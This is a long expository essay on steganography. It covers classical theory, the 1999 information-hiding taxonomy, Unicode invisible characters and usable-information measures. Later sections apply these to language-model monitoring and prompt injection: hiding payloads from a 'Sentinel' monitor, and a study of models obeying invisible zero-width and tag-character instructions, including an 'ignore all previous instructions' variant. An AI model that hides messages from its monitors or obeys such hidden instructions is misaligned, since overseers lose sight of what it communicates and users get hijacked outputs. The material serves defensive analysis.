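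The law does not apply to perfect systems because they leave the distribution unchanged, so additional carriers give Willie no additional evidence. Their safe payload grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover, which is why the scheme of Hopper and colleagues can hide one bit in every block without contradicting the law.

### The unknown cover distribution

All these results compare carriers that hold payloads with a distribution of innocent carriers, but nobody knows that distribution for real letters or photographs. Ker asks how anyone could know that a real-world system is perfect, and describes statistical models of covers as very inaccurate.

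This is a more serious problem for steganography than for encryption. A random key that Alice uses only once makes her ciphertext random whatever language she writes in, so the cipher's designer doesn't need to know anything about her letters. But to hide bits in her closings, she has to know how she ordinarily closes a letter, including whether she writes "Yours" after a quarrel or tends not to use the same word three times in a row. If she gets this wrong, the proof of security doesn't apply to her. Petitcolas and colleagues remark that steganography depends much more than cryptography on understanding the sources of information involved. They think this helps explain why nobody had been able to prove how much can safely be hidden in covers in general.

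Anderson and Petitcolas reason that someone who completely understood a source of letters could build a perfect compressor for them, which would reduce each letter to random-looking bits with no redundancy. Alice could then feed her encrypted message into the decompressor, which would output an acceptable letter. They conclude that where efficient compression exists, hiding a message is usually either trivial or impossible, depending on the circumstances. Practical steganography depends on the difference between a source and the best model of it.

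Willie may know more about that gap than Alice does. He may be willing to do more work than she did, and he can estimate how she writes more accurately as he sees more of her letters. He may also have better technology, especially if he keeps the carriers and examines them years later. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a pirate in 2047 who attacks a mark in a music recording from 1997. A low D under today's model of the cover therefore doesn't guarantee much against a later inspector.

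Willie doesn't know the cover distribution either. Cachin's limit applies to a warden who knows both distributions exactly, and a real warden usually does worse. Willie can't calculate his false-alarm rate, so he has to measure it on letters he has good reason to think are innocent.

### Covers from a language model

When a language model writes the carrier, the carrier's distribution is known. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and anyone with the same model and preceding text can compute the same probabilities. Alice then doesn't need to estimate what ordinary carriers look like, as long as those also come from that model.

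Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 methods of hiding messages in text and described a shift from heuristic to provable security. They compared six provably secure methods. Two from 2021 alter the model's distribution, and four from 2023 to 2026 leave it unchanged at every step. In Cachin's terms, D is zero for these four when the cover is the model's ordinary output.

Pang and Bai (2026) present another such scheme in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* and state its guarantee in the computational form. Their warden knows the model, the tokenizer and every detail of the scheme except the key. With a realistic amount of computing time, he can distinguish text that contains a payload from the model's ordinary output only negligibly better than by guessing. They also prove that Bob recovers the message with only a negligible probability of error.

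The payload in their scheme can approach the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the model's choice of tokens was. If each choice is as unpredictable as a pick from four equally likely tokens, each token has two bits of entropy, and the 96 bits of MEET AT NOON need at least 48 tokens. Large language models often give one token nearly all the probability, so the real number may be much higher. The number of tokens still grows in proportion to the length of the message, as we would expect from Ker's account of perfect systems.

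The guarantee requires both Alice and Bob to have the model's full next-token probabilities for any preceding text. Pang and Bai exclude cases where the two have different access or can see only the model's output. In practice, Bob may also decode the message wrongly because of how text is split into tokens. Alice's model might write "newspaper" as two tokens, "news" and "paper", while Bob's tokenizer reads it as one, and he may reconstruct the wrong choices from that point on. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies. Only one both eliminates such errors and leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and they describe doing so with little computation as an open challenge.

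A more basic limit is that these proofs compare Alice's letters with other outputs of the model, not with letters she writes herself. If Willie knows her style, or knows that prisoners have no access to a chat assistant, a fluent letter from a language model is suspicious whether or not it contains a payload. The same letter would not stand out if half the prison's mail came from that assistant. The schemes replace a cover whose distribution nobody knows with one whose distribution Alice and Bob can compute, and how well this works depends on how common such text is in the prison's mail.

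Willie can destroy the payload even when the carrier is entirely ordinary. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden with no limits on what he may alter could replace every message with a fresh draw from the same distribution. He could do this by having a language model generate a new letter from the same prompt. The new letter would look as normal as Alice's and contain nothing for Bob, but if the writer was innocent, it might no longer say what they meant.

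## The taxonomy of Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn

Alice and Bob hide information so that Willie, the inspector, won't know they are plotting. Other people hide it for other reasons. A film studio may want to trace pirated copies, and someone who contacts an abuse helpline may want to keep their name out of it. In their 1999 survey, Petitcolas and colleagues arranged all these activities in one tree, with steganography as one of four main branches:

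- Information hiding
  - Covert channels
  - Steganography
    - Technical steganography
    - Linguistic steganography
  - Anonymity
  - Copyright marking
    - Robust copyright marking
      - Fingerprinting
      - Watermarking
        - Imperceptible watermarking
        - Visible watermarking
    - Fragile watermarking

### The four branches

A covert channel is a communication path that was not meant to carry information. Computer screens, for example, give off radio waves from which someone with a modified television can reconstruct the picture several hundred metres away. Anderson and Kuhn had shown that software can hide data in the screen's picture so that the user doesn't notice them but a modified receiver can recover them. Covert channels worry the designers of systems that keep secret and public data apart, because a malicious program could use one to pass secrets to the public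 side.

The survey divides steganography into two sub-branches, technical and linguistic, but explains only the first, which the tree's caption describes as hiding messages physically. Herodotus, for example, tells how Histiaeus shaved the head of his most trusted slave, tattooed a message on it and waited for the hair to grow back. A fair example of linguistic steganography from the survey is the "Ave Maria" code of Johannes Trithemius, which replaces each letter of a message with a word or phrase from a table, so that the result reads like a prayer.

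According to the annotated bibliography by Petitcolas and colleagues, the historian David Kahn divided linguistic techniques further, into semagrams, which use some kind of sign language, and open codes, in which certain words have prearranged meanings. Alice's sentence about the neighbours being back is an open code. But Kahn's division doesn't fit the survey's modern examples, most of which the caption assigns to linguistic steganography or copyright marking. For example, the program MP3Stego hides information in a music file while compressing it. A music file is neither a physical hiding place nor a piece of language, so "linguistic" in the caption seems to mean little more than "not physical".

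Anonymity hides who is communicating. An anonymous remailer, for instance, forwards an email without revealing its sender. If the prison had one, Willie could read a whole letter and still not know which prisoner wrote it.

Copyright marking adds information about ownership or use to a work. The marks have to withstand attack, because pirates will try to erase them. A robust mark is one that nobody can feasibly remove or make useless without destroying the work.

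A fingerprint is a robust mark that works like a hidden serial number and identifies the customer who passed a copy on. In a system called Chameleon, a broadcaster encrypts a recording once and gives each subscriber a slightly different key. Each key produces slightly different inaudible errors in the decrypted sound, which identify the subscriber. Anderson and Petitcolas report that more than four subscribers would have to collude to remove all the evidence.

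A watermark is the same in every copy and identifies the owner. Patchwork, an imperceptible watermark for pictures, uses a pseudorandom generator to select pairs of pixels and slightly increases the contrast within each pair. Suppose the difference in brightness between the two pixels of a pair averages zero, with a standard deviation of 60 levels. Making one pixel a level brighter and the other a level darker shifts the difference by two, which nobody can see. But over 10,000 pairs the standard error of the average is only 60/√10,000, or 0.6, so someone who knows the pairs can clearly detect a shift of two. With suitable settings the mark survives JPEG compression, but it holds only one bit.

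A visible watermark may be a company logo laid over a picture. IBM used visible marks on images from the Vatican Library. The marks left the documents suitable for research but discouraged people from publishing them illegally for profit.

A fragile watermark breaks when someone changes the work too much. It could help to show a court that nobody has doctored a photograph.

### The 1996 workshop

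Petitcolas and colleagues based the tree on Pfitzmann's *Information Hiding Terminology* (1996), a four-page report from the first international workshop on information hiding, held in Cambridge that year. It gives the results of an informal plenary meeting at the workshop, where participants agreed on names for the parts of a hiding operation. The sender hides embedded data in a cover using a key, which produces a stego-object, and the recipient extracts the data with the same key or a related one. The embedded data are the payload, and the stego-object is the carrier once it contains the payload. The participants may not have agreed on every branch of the tree, since the survey calls it only "based on" Pfitzmann's report, which also includes proposals beyond what the meeting settled.

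The participants in the Isaac Newton Institute's *Workshop on Information Hiding* (1996) needed common terms because they came from separate fields. The programme begins with Kahn on the history of steganography and continues with talks on covert channels, anonymous addresses and watermarks for images. Each of the four main branches of the taxonomy's tree had at least two talks, so the tree partly reflects who attended.

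The tree has no branch for unobtrusive communications, such as spread-spectrum radio, although the survey discusses such radio at some length. The *Preface* (2001) to the proceedings of the fourth workshop lists unobtrusive communications among five approaches that researchers discussed at the first, and the other four match the tree. A spread-spectrum transmitter sends a signal that looks like noise to anyone without the key. A receiver with the key can pick it up even when it is over 100 times weaker than the atmospheric background noise. This conceals the existence of a message, as steganography does, but the cover is background noise instead of a letter or a picture.

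The boundaries between the branches were also unsettled. The *Call for Papers* for the second Workshop on Information Hiding, in 1998, mentioned steganography as one of several "anonymity services". That same year, Anderson and Petitcolas defined steganography broadly enough to include hiding copyright marks and serial numbers. In 1999, Petitcolas, Anderson and Markus Kuhn made copyright marking a separate branch.

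### Purpose and means

The main branches differ mostly in purpose. Steganography keeps a communication secret, anonymity protects the people involved, and copyright marking protects a work. Covert channels instead differ from ordinary communication in the path the information takes. Below the main branches, the criterion changes from level to level. Steganography divides into physical and other methods. Copyright marks divide by how well they withstand alteration, then by whether they identify a customer or an owner, and then by whether people can see them.

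Copyright marking has the most subdivisions, probably because it was growing fastest. By the survey's count, publications on digital watermarking rose from 2 in 1992 to 103 in 1998. The terms had not quite settled there either, since the taxonomy places "fragile watermarking" outside the branch called "watermarking".

Because the taxonomy sorts techniques by purpose first, the same technique can belong in several places. In one electronic publishing project, the publishers shifted lines of text up or down by a three-hundredth of an inch to represent zeros and ones. Most people couldn't notice the shifts, which survived repeated photocopying. The project used them to encode copyright messages, which are watermarks, and serial numbers, which are fingerprints. Similarly, Anderson and Petitcolas write that Margaret Thatcher apparently had cabinet word processors programmed to encode their identity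 in the spacing between words so that she could trace leaks. If Alice shifted lines to send Bob a secret message, the same technique would be steganography. An inspector who finds shifted lines knows the method but can't classify it without knowing the sender's purpose.

The purpose also determines what counts as a successful attack. Alice fails if Willie detects her message, but the owner of a video may not mind if everyone knows it has a watermark. A pirate has to make the mark useless, by removing it or by adding so many others that a court can't tell which is genuine, so even a visible watermark can belong to a field called information hiding. Anonymity doesn't require an unseen message either, since everyone may read an email sent through a remailer.

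Prisoners sometimes need robustness too. The survey describes a "supraliminal" channel, in which a prisoner writes a short story and encodes the message in the sequence of towns where the story is set. If the towns matter enough to the plot, Willie can't change them without ruining the story, so he must either let it through or block it. The survey applies the same principle to robust copyright marks, which should usually go into the parts of a work that people notice most.

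### Encoding, encryption and the 2026 formulation

The taxonomy has no branch for encryption or encoding. Petitcolas and colleagues instead contrast steganography with cryptography in their introduction, a contrast that matches Shannon's 1949 distinction between concealment and "true" secrecy.

They don't draw a similar contrast with encoding, which in the survey is usually a step in hiding something. Francis Bacon's "biliterarie alphabet", for example, first encodes each letter of the message as five binary digits, then hides the digits by printing each letter of an innocent text in one of two typefaces, one for 0 and the other for 1. MEETATNOON would need 50 letters of cover text. Anyone who noticed the typefaces and knew the code could decode the message, but the irregular printing of Bacon's time made the typefaces harder to notice.

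In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) nevertheless credit the survey with an "encoding-vs-steganography distinction". They write that the question is partly whether someone can decode the payload, but also "whether the carrier gives the inspection layer a textual or structural signal to inspect".

The survey supports the general idea, since a signal in the carrier would break its rule that an opponent must have no grounds for suspicion. But Sinha and Chavan refer to encoding where the survey refers to cryptography. The difference matters to an inspector like Willie, who can read a payload encoded in Base64 but not one encrypted with a sound cipher.

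They also added the inspection layer. The survey assumes an opponent who knows the hiding method, whereas a single check receives one view of the input and may have no information about the method. A carrier can therefore pass the check and still be insecure by the survey's definition. For example, Schott's music scores would pass a check that looked only for words.

Finally, Sinha and Chavan's "textual or structural" is narrower than the survey's "grounds for suspicion", unless "structural" is read very broadly. The last digits of a picture's pixel values may show a statistical oddity even if the picture contains no text and its file is well formed. Sinha and Chavan's wording is useful for describing a particular check, but passing that check doesn't show that a carrier meets the survey's standard.

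### Later classifications

As research on information hiding spread to networks, industrial equipment and file systems, each field developed its own terms. The Information Hiding Patterns Project, a group of scientists from ten institutions in five countries, is trying to unify them. *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione et al., 2025) classifies methods by which part of the carrier the sender acts on and what the sender does to it. It leaves out the sender's purpose.

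They call such a part an element. It can be a pixel, a character, a network packet or a sensor, or a property of one of these, such as a packet's size. The basic operation is modulation, in which the sender selects one of an element's possible states or values. For example, the TTL field of an internet packet can hold any number from 0 to 255, and a sender can choose the number to represent part of a payload. When Alice chooses between "Love" and "Yours", she is modulating the closing of her letter.

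Occurrence is a special case in which the sender changes when, where or how many times something appears. If Alice posted her letter on Monday for a 1 and on Tuesday for a 0, she would be using positioning in time. Changing the number of elements is enumeration, as when a document has 100 letters for one message and 101 for another. All these are embedding patterns. The related paper *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (2025) distinguishes them from representation patterns, which derive from them and describe how the secret message is represented.

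The project leaves purpose out of its classification, so it counts network and local covert channels as kinds of steganography, although the 1999 taxonomy gave them a separate branch. A fingerprint and a secret letter that both use line spacing fall under the same pattern. This suits an inspector, who can often see what someone did to a carrier without knowing why. Many current countermeasures work only for a specific channel, and the project also hopes that designers will be able to adapt one countermeasure to many channels that share a pattern.

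The catalogue entry *Network Reserved/Unused State/Value Modulation* describes one such pattern, in which a sender puts a payload in values that a network standard reserves or leaves unused. It includes cases from several internet protocols. The spare bits at the end of a Base64 string can carry a payload in text in a similar way, so an inspector who knows the network pattern has a reason to check them.

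Yan and colleagues classify only methods for text, which they first divide into those that modify an existing text and those that generate a new one. Modification methods include format-based methods, which change spaces, punctuation or layout, and methods that replace words with synonyms or rewrite sentences. They call the format-based methods non-linguistic, a stricter use of "linguistic" than in the 1999 caption. They sort generation methods by whether they mainly aim for security, efficiency or robustness.

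Generative steganography doesn't fit the 1996 vocabulary because it needs no cover. Alice and Bob share a prompt, and the model writes a text that contains the payload from the start, so no version without the payload exists for Willie to compare it with. Wendzel and colleagues allow for this by defining an element as something the sender may create, modify or deploy.

### Three cases on the tree

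A payload can reach a language model as invisible characters in text, instructions in an image or data in numeric fields. None of the three has a single obvious place on the 1999 tree.

| Case | 1999 tree | 2025 patterns | 2026 text survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters in text | Steganography or copyright marking, by purpose | Modulation, enumeration or positioning of characters | Format-based modification |
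| Instructions in an image | Steganography if concealed; no clear place if legible | Modulation of pixel colours | Outside its scope |
| Data in numeric fields | Steganography, watermark or fingerprint, by purpose | Modulation of values | Outside its scope |

Some characters in the standard character sets take up no visible space, so a reader doesn't see them, but a program that reads the bytes finds them. If Alice uses them to write to Bob, they are steganography, but they don't fit naturally into either the technical or the linguistic sub-branch, because the method isn't physical and uses no words. The closest precedent in the survey is Aeneas the Tactician's proposal to make tiny holes above or below letters of a cover text, where the contrast between black ink and white paper masked them. That was technical steganography, because someone had to pierce the paper. If a publisher uses invisible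 characters to number the copies of a document, they are a fingerprint, but a poor one, since a normaliser can delete them without changing the visible text.

An instruction in an image may be plain to read, like a line across a photograph that says "reply in French". The nearest branch of the taxonomy is visible watermarking, which also puts readable marks on pictures, but the line has nothing to do with copyright and nobody has hidden it. Words that are visible only under certain conditions are closer to camouflage. The survey describes a camouflaged image from the sixteenth century, an engraving that shows a strange landscape from the front and portraits of famous kings from the side. A picture whose writing appears only after a program enlarges or brightens it uses a similar idea.

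Copyright marking can also include a payload that instructs a machine. The DVD consortium wanted television broadcasts to contain a mark meaning "copy once only" and commercial videos to contain one meaning "never copy", and compliant players would have followed these instructions. The owner's purpose determines the mark's branch on the tree, whether the payload is a name or a command.

Publishers of logarithm tables in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries deliberately introduced errors in the last digits. If the same errors appear in every copy, they work as a watermark. Vendors of databases and mailing lists insert bogus entries to identify customers who resell them, which is fingerprinting. Hiding a payload for Bob in the last digits of a list of measurements would be steganography. Wendzel and colleagues would classify both this and the altered logarithms as modulation.

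An inspector would still find the logarithms much easier to check than the thermometer readings. The logarithm of 7 is 0.8450980 to seven places, so if a table gives 0.8450981, anyone who recomputes it can see that the entry is wrong, though not whether the error was deliberate. An inspector can't recompute the last digit of a thermometer reading such as 21.37 degrees, so he has to know how that thermometer's readings normally vary to judge whether the digit is unusual.

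## Evidence for one inspector, nothing for another

Suppose Alice writes Bob two letters that both contain the word NOON, and in one of them she puts a zero-width space, an invisible character, between the two Os. They have agreed that the extra character means "go" and its absence means "stay". Willie reads the letters on a screen, where the word looks the same in both, so he has no evidence of a payload. A program that reads the bytes finds evidence immediately, because the word takes four bytes in one letter and seven in the other, where the zero-width space adds three in UTF-8.

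A text classifier, which sorts texts into harmless and suspicious, may miss the difference because it works on tokens. If the normaliser deletes zero-width characters, both words produce the same tokens. If the normaliser keeps them, the tokens may differ, but the classifier can detect this only if it was trained to use the difference.

Whether a payload is hidden therefore depends on the inspector as well as the carrier.

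### What invisible characters are for

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes some characters that have no shape of their own and exist to affect the text around them. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, explains that the zero-width space marks possible word or line breaks in languages that don't put visible spaces between words, such as Thai, Khmer and Japanese. A word joiner prevents a break, so a writer can put one before the plus sign in "base+delta" to keep the line from breaking there.

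Two other invisible characters control how letters connect. Letters in Arabic script normally join, and a zero-width non-joiner breaks a connection that the software would otherwise make. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which six letters spell "names", but mean "a letter" when a non-joiner is placed between the fourth and fifth. The zero-width joiner signals to the software that letters should connect more closely. Without one, the first part of Sri Lanka's name in Sinhala looks unacceptable.

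Emoji use invisible characters too. The woman astronaut emoji is a woman and a rocket linked by an invisible joiner. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell out a code for Scotland. If Alice signs a letter with a red heart, the heart usually comes with a variation selector, an invisible character that specifies the form of the character before it.

A filter that treated any invisible character as evidence of a payload would flag Persian newspapers. A stricter rule is more reasonable for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and the Consortium's default security profile has excluded both joiners from them since version 15.0. But the Consortium warns that a blanket exclusion makes it impossible to write common words of some languages correctly. It suggests that systems that need to support natural spelling allow joiners only where they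 are needed, such as a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the general rules allow look the same with and without one.

### Context as the signal

Most of these invisible characters are classed in Unicode as "default ignorable". The Unicode Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points*, an older extract from the standard, specified that programs should not display such a character if they didn't support it, so a reader with old software would see ordinary text instead of a row of boxes.

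*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes an exception for "misplaced" default ignorable characters. Programs would display each one as a missing character, typically an empty box, because misplaced characters can hide information from users, including for prompt injection. A character is misplaced if it has no reasonable interpretation in its context. Examples include a variation selector after a line break, a tag character outside a valid emoji, and, almost always, two identical joiners in a row. Before the proposal, other organisations had been drafting specifications that used variation selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text, relying on software to ignore the selectors.

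The Unicode Consortium (2026) acknowledged in May that its earlier wording on variation sequences had not been completely clear. Version 18.0, released in September, explains valid and invalid uses of variation selectors and suggests that software should show the invalid ones, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters*. If Willie's software follows that advice, a letter from Alice that gave him no signal last year may be full of boxes this year, even though its bytes are the same.

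The proposed criteria are deliberately narrow. Alice's single zero-width space in NOON meets none of them, though an inspector who reads the bytes can still ask why a four-letter English word needs a break in the middle. A selector after a suitable base character also stays invisible if the combination has no assigned meaning, because a later version of Unicode might assign one. An inspector can check such combinations against the Consortium's published lists.

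Some security tools discard this evidence. To find names that look alike, the Consortium's method reduces each name to a "skeleton" in which similar characters have a common form, so "paypal" matches a version that contains a Cyrillic а. The method also deletes all default ignorable characters, which gives both versions of NOON the same skeleton. A program can still report that the strings differ but look the same if it compares the originals as well as the skeletons, but one that receives only a skeleton cannot detect that anything was deleted.

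### A grid for one inspector

The forms of MEET AT NOON fit into a grid for a given inspector. Suppose Willie reads letters on a screen for their meaning, knows the common public encodings and has no keys. The rows show whether a letter gives him a signal, and the columns show whether he could decode the payload if someone told him where to look.

| | Decodable without a key | Not decodable without a key |
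|---|---|---|
| Signal | MEET AT NOON in plain text; TUVFVCBBVCBOT09O | JUOWRFOVNP |
| No signal | The initials of the sentence about Mum, in a better-written version | "The neighbours are back"; encrypted bits in the closings of 96 letters |

A payload in invisible characters also belongs in the bottom right-hand cell for this Willie, even if Alice wrote it using a public rule. Knowing the rule would not help him, because the screen doesn't show the characters. With the encrypted closings, he has all the data but lacks the key.

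The entries depend on the inspector. The next table compares Willie at his screen, a program that looks only for misplaced invisible characters, and Willie after he has searched Bob's cell and found the cipher key and the list of agreed phrases.

| Form of the message | Willie at his screen | Misplaced-character check | Willie with key and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Signal | No signal | Signal |
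| Base64 | Signal | No signal | Signal |
| JUOWRFOVNP | Signal | No signal | Signal |
| Initials | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| "The neighbours are back" | No signal | No signal | Signal |
| A run of variation selectors | No signal | Signal | No signal |

The program flags the run of variation selectors, which Willie misses even with the key and the list, but it doesn't flag MEET AT NOON in plain text. JUOWRFOVNP was already conspicuous before the search, so finding the key only makes it readable. Finding the list makes the sentence about the neighbours both readable and suspicious, because Willie can now see that it can mean something else. He still can't be certain that it carries a payload, since the neighbours may really be back.

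### Four cases that strain the grid

Shannon mentioned a "fake covering cryptogram" among his concealment systems without describing one. Suppose Alice puts the whole sentence about Mum into a Caesar cipher. Willie sees gibberish, shifts the letters back and finds family news. He may think he has uncovered the secret and never look at the initials. Both payloads are in the same letter, but the family news belongs in the top left cell of the grid and MEETATNOON in the bottom left, so each payload has to be classified separately. The decoy is also risky for Alice, because family news doesn't need a cipher and Willie may wonder why she used one. In the prison, the gibberish alone would put her in solitary confinement.

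Ciphertext can also turn up where an inspector expects it. Suppose one letter in a thousand holds a forbidden message, always as ciphertext. In the prison, only one innocent letter in 10,000 contains anything similar, so when Willie sees JUOWRFOVNP, the probability of a forbidden message rises from 0.1% to about 91%. In an office where people encrypt nine innocent letters in ten, the same line raises it only to 0.11%. If they encrypted every letter, it would stay at 0.1%. The inspector would then know that each letter contained a message he couldn't read, but the ciphertext wouldn't help him find the forbidden ones. He would have the same view and tools as in the prison, but a different cover distribution, so a description of the inspector has to include what he normally sees.

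Suppose an email has a photograph attached with "reply in French" written across it, and a filter checks only the email's text. A person reads the words immediately. The filter gets no signal because it doesn't examine the picture, so no one had to hide anything. An undetectable payload would give the same result for a different reason, and the result here doesn't show how well the words would withstand inspection. A system can at least record that the email had an image the filter didn't examine. That record separates "not inspected" from "no signal", and a report that labels both "clean" is misleading.

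An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often an image, calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the output is "cat", and otherwise it is "dog". Suppose a picture scores 60. Making every pixel with a positive weight one level darker, and every pixel with a negative weight one level brighter, lowers the score by 100 to −40. The output is now "dog", although nobody looking at the picture would notice a change. Real classifiers are more complicated, but a common explanation of their errors is that small changes add up across many pixels in a similar way.

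The perturbation can have a row in the grid, because a person sees no sign of it while a program with the original picture can find every altered pixel. But it fits neither column, because there is no message to decode. Calling it an instruction to answer "dog", in a language that only the classifier understands, just describes its effect, and a scratch on a camera lens could have the same effect without being an instruction. If Alice and Bob had agreed that a picture labelled "dog" means "go", however, the perturbation would carry a message, and the classifier would decode it for Bob. Without some such agreement, there is no hidden text to find, and an inspector should instead examine what the input does to the model.

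### Usable information

Willie at his screen lacks data that the byte-level program has, and he lacks a key for JUOWRFOVNP. An inspector may also have enough data in principle but too little time to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to what an observer can do with it.

Their observer tries to predict an unknown quantity Y, such as the content of a payload, and may or may not see some data X, such as the carrier. The observer has to choose a predictive model from a permitted set, V. A model gives a probability to each possible value of Y and pays a cost of −log2 of the probability it gave to the true one, so a confident mistake is expensive. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost that any model in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with X. The usable information is the reduction:

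I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

In the NOON example, Y is "go" or "stay", each with a probability of one half. Without the letter, the best prediction assigns one half to each, for a loss of one bit. If V contains only models that use the displayed page, the letter doesn't reduce this loss, because both versions look the same. The usable information is therefore zero. If V includes a model that reads bytes, the loss falls to zero and the letter provides one bit of usable information.

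The same measure accounts for limits on computing power. Xu and colleagues consider a text encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so in Shannon's theory the ciphertext has as much information as the plain text about anything one might want to predict. For a human or a machine-learning model, the ciphertext has almost no usable information. Decrypting it increases the usable information, but under Shannon's measure no processing can make data more informative about something else. The two measures agree when V contains every possible function.

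Xu and colleagues credit Shannon with showing that perfect secrecy is "(essentially) impossible" against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice's one-time key is the exception, so no observer without the key can learn anything from JUOWRFOVNP about which ten-letter message she sent.

The formula can express both questions in the grid. For the signal question, Y is whether the carrier holds a payload, and V is the set of tests the inspector runs. For the decoding question, Y is the payload's content, and V includes every public decoding rule he could apply to what he sees. JUOWRFOVNP gives Willie in the prison a lot of information about whether there is a payload and almost none about its content. Because the measure is an average over all letters, it can be small even when detection is perfect. If only one letter in a thousand holds a payload, a perfect detector gets 0.011 bits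 per letter.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information" and also gives a version for single inputs. This version is negative when the model would have done better without the input, which can happen with an adversarial perturbation. If a model gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of one half without the picture and one in fifty with an altered version, the altered picture provides about −4.6 bits of usable information.

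### The steganographic gap

Xu and colleagues' measure describes one observer at a time. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare two. The Receiver can decode the hidden content. The Sentinel has similar abilities but doesn't know the encoding scheme. Each performs a task with and without the message, and the usable information is the improvement in a score such as accuracy. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

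Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Suppose Bob, the Receiver, and the Sentinel must each guess which of four equally likely times Alice has chosen for the meeting. Without a letter, each is right 25% of the time. If the letter says that the neighbours are back, Bob is always right and the Sentinel is still right only 25% of the time. Bob improves by 75 percentage points and the Sentinel by none, so the gap is 75 points. If Alice writes MEET AT NOON in plain text, both improve by 75 points and the gap is zero. The same is true of Base64 if the Sentinel recognises it. If the Sentinel can use the letter about the neighbours to narrow the choice to two times, it is right half the time and the gap falls to 50 points. Anwar and colleagues also divide the gap by the Receiver's improvement. In this last case the result is two thirds, which is the share of the usable information that only Bob can get.

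They call a message steganographic if the gap is positive. For the task of guessing the time, JUOWRFOVNP qualifies because Bob has the key and the Sentinel doesn't. Yet anyone can see that the line is a cipher, so it isn't steganography by the definition of Petitcolas and colleagues. For this task, the gap measures who can decode the payload, not whether the carrier shows signs of a hidden message.

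The distinction returns if the task is to say whether a letter holds a payload. Both observers can tell that JUOWRFOVNP does, so the gap is about zero. Only Bob knows what to look for in the sentence about the neighbours, so the gap there is positive. Anwar and colleagues say that their framework reduces to the classical information-theoretic one when the task is to detect a payload. Anyone who reports a steganographic gap therefore needs to specify both the task and the Sentinel.

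### Whether the distinction is too relative

If every answer depends on the inspector, the word "hidden" may seem useless. Any carrier is hidden from some inspector. The misplaced-character check, for example, passed a message in plain text. A developer could excuse a weak filter by calling every attack it missed steganography. It also seems odd that a letter could change category because Willie updated his software.

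The usual reply is to specify the inspector in the claim. "Hidden" alone is then incomplete, but "gives no signal in the displayed page, to a reader who expects ordinary family letters" is a claim that two people can check and should agree on. Anwar and colleagues point out that the classical definitions are relative too, since a scheme may be secure for one assumed cover distribution or level of computing power and insecure for another. Petitcolas and colleagues assume a very strong inspector in their definition, one who understands the method and lacks only the key. A payload that gives this inspector no signal gives none to a weaker one who sees the same carrier or only part of it. The reverse doesn't follow, so the developer can't call an attack steganography just because his own filter missed it.

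The reply makes the distinction more or less exact depending on whether the payload is in the inspector's view. If two inputs are identical in a view, no check on that view can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. A developer can establish this for the two versions of NOON by displaying both and comparing the pictures, without knowing anything about how people write letters.

When the view does contain the payload, as with the closings of Alice's letters, the signal depends not only on the view but also on how often she would ordinarily write "Love", which Willie can only estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples. For typical sets of models, halving the error bound takes about four times as many samples, and richer sets need more. To measure a signal this way, an inspector needs both letters he knows hold payloads and letters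 he knows are innocent. He can plant the payloads himself, but his estimate will then cover only the hiding methods he thought of.

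## Who decodes a payload sent to a language model

Bob can decode the closings of Alice's letters because they agreed on a rule and a key in advance. A language model shares no secret rule or key with a stranger who emails it, so it has to recover any hidden instruction from the email itself, using rules that are public or easy to guess. An inspector has the same email and can use the same rules. By Shannon's definition, a system without a key has no secrecy, so a message hidden for a language model should be much easier to uncover than one hidden for Bob.

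The full argument has three steps:

1. A payload works only if some stage of the system turns it into something the model acts on.
2. That stage belongs to the defender's system.
3. The defender can therefore run that stage first and inspect the result.

The argument is strongest when an ordinary program does the decoding. If an extractor pulls a hidden sentence out of a CV, the defender can read the extractor's output before it reaches the model. The argument is weaker when the model does the decoding, because there may be no intermediate text to read. Application developers also often rent the model from another company, so they can run it but can't look inside it.

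### Invisible instructions in trivia questions

If the first step is right, an input can contain a payload that has no effect. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow instructions that a person can't see. Each of its 30 trivia questions had a correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. One method wrote the instruction in binary using two kinds of zero-width character, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible ones. The other used one invisible tag character per letter.

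Graves also varied the system prompt, which contains an application developer's instructions to the model. One version gave no hint, a second named the invisible characters and mentioned that they held an instruction, and a third explained the decoding rule in full. A fourth combined the full rule with a more aggressive payload that ordered the model to ignore all previous instructions. With a control version that hid nothing, there were 270 cases. Graves tested five models on them, with and without a tool for running Python code, and repeated runs produced 8,308 outputs.

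An output counted as compliant if it contained only the hidden answer. The rates over all cases with a hidden instruction were as follows.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Both columns come from the same questions with the same invisible characters, so an inspector reading the bytes would have seen no difference between them. Yet Sonnet complied four times as often when it could run code. An inspector can tell from the bytes that a payload is present, but not whether a particular model can decode it.

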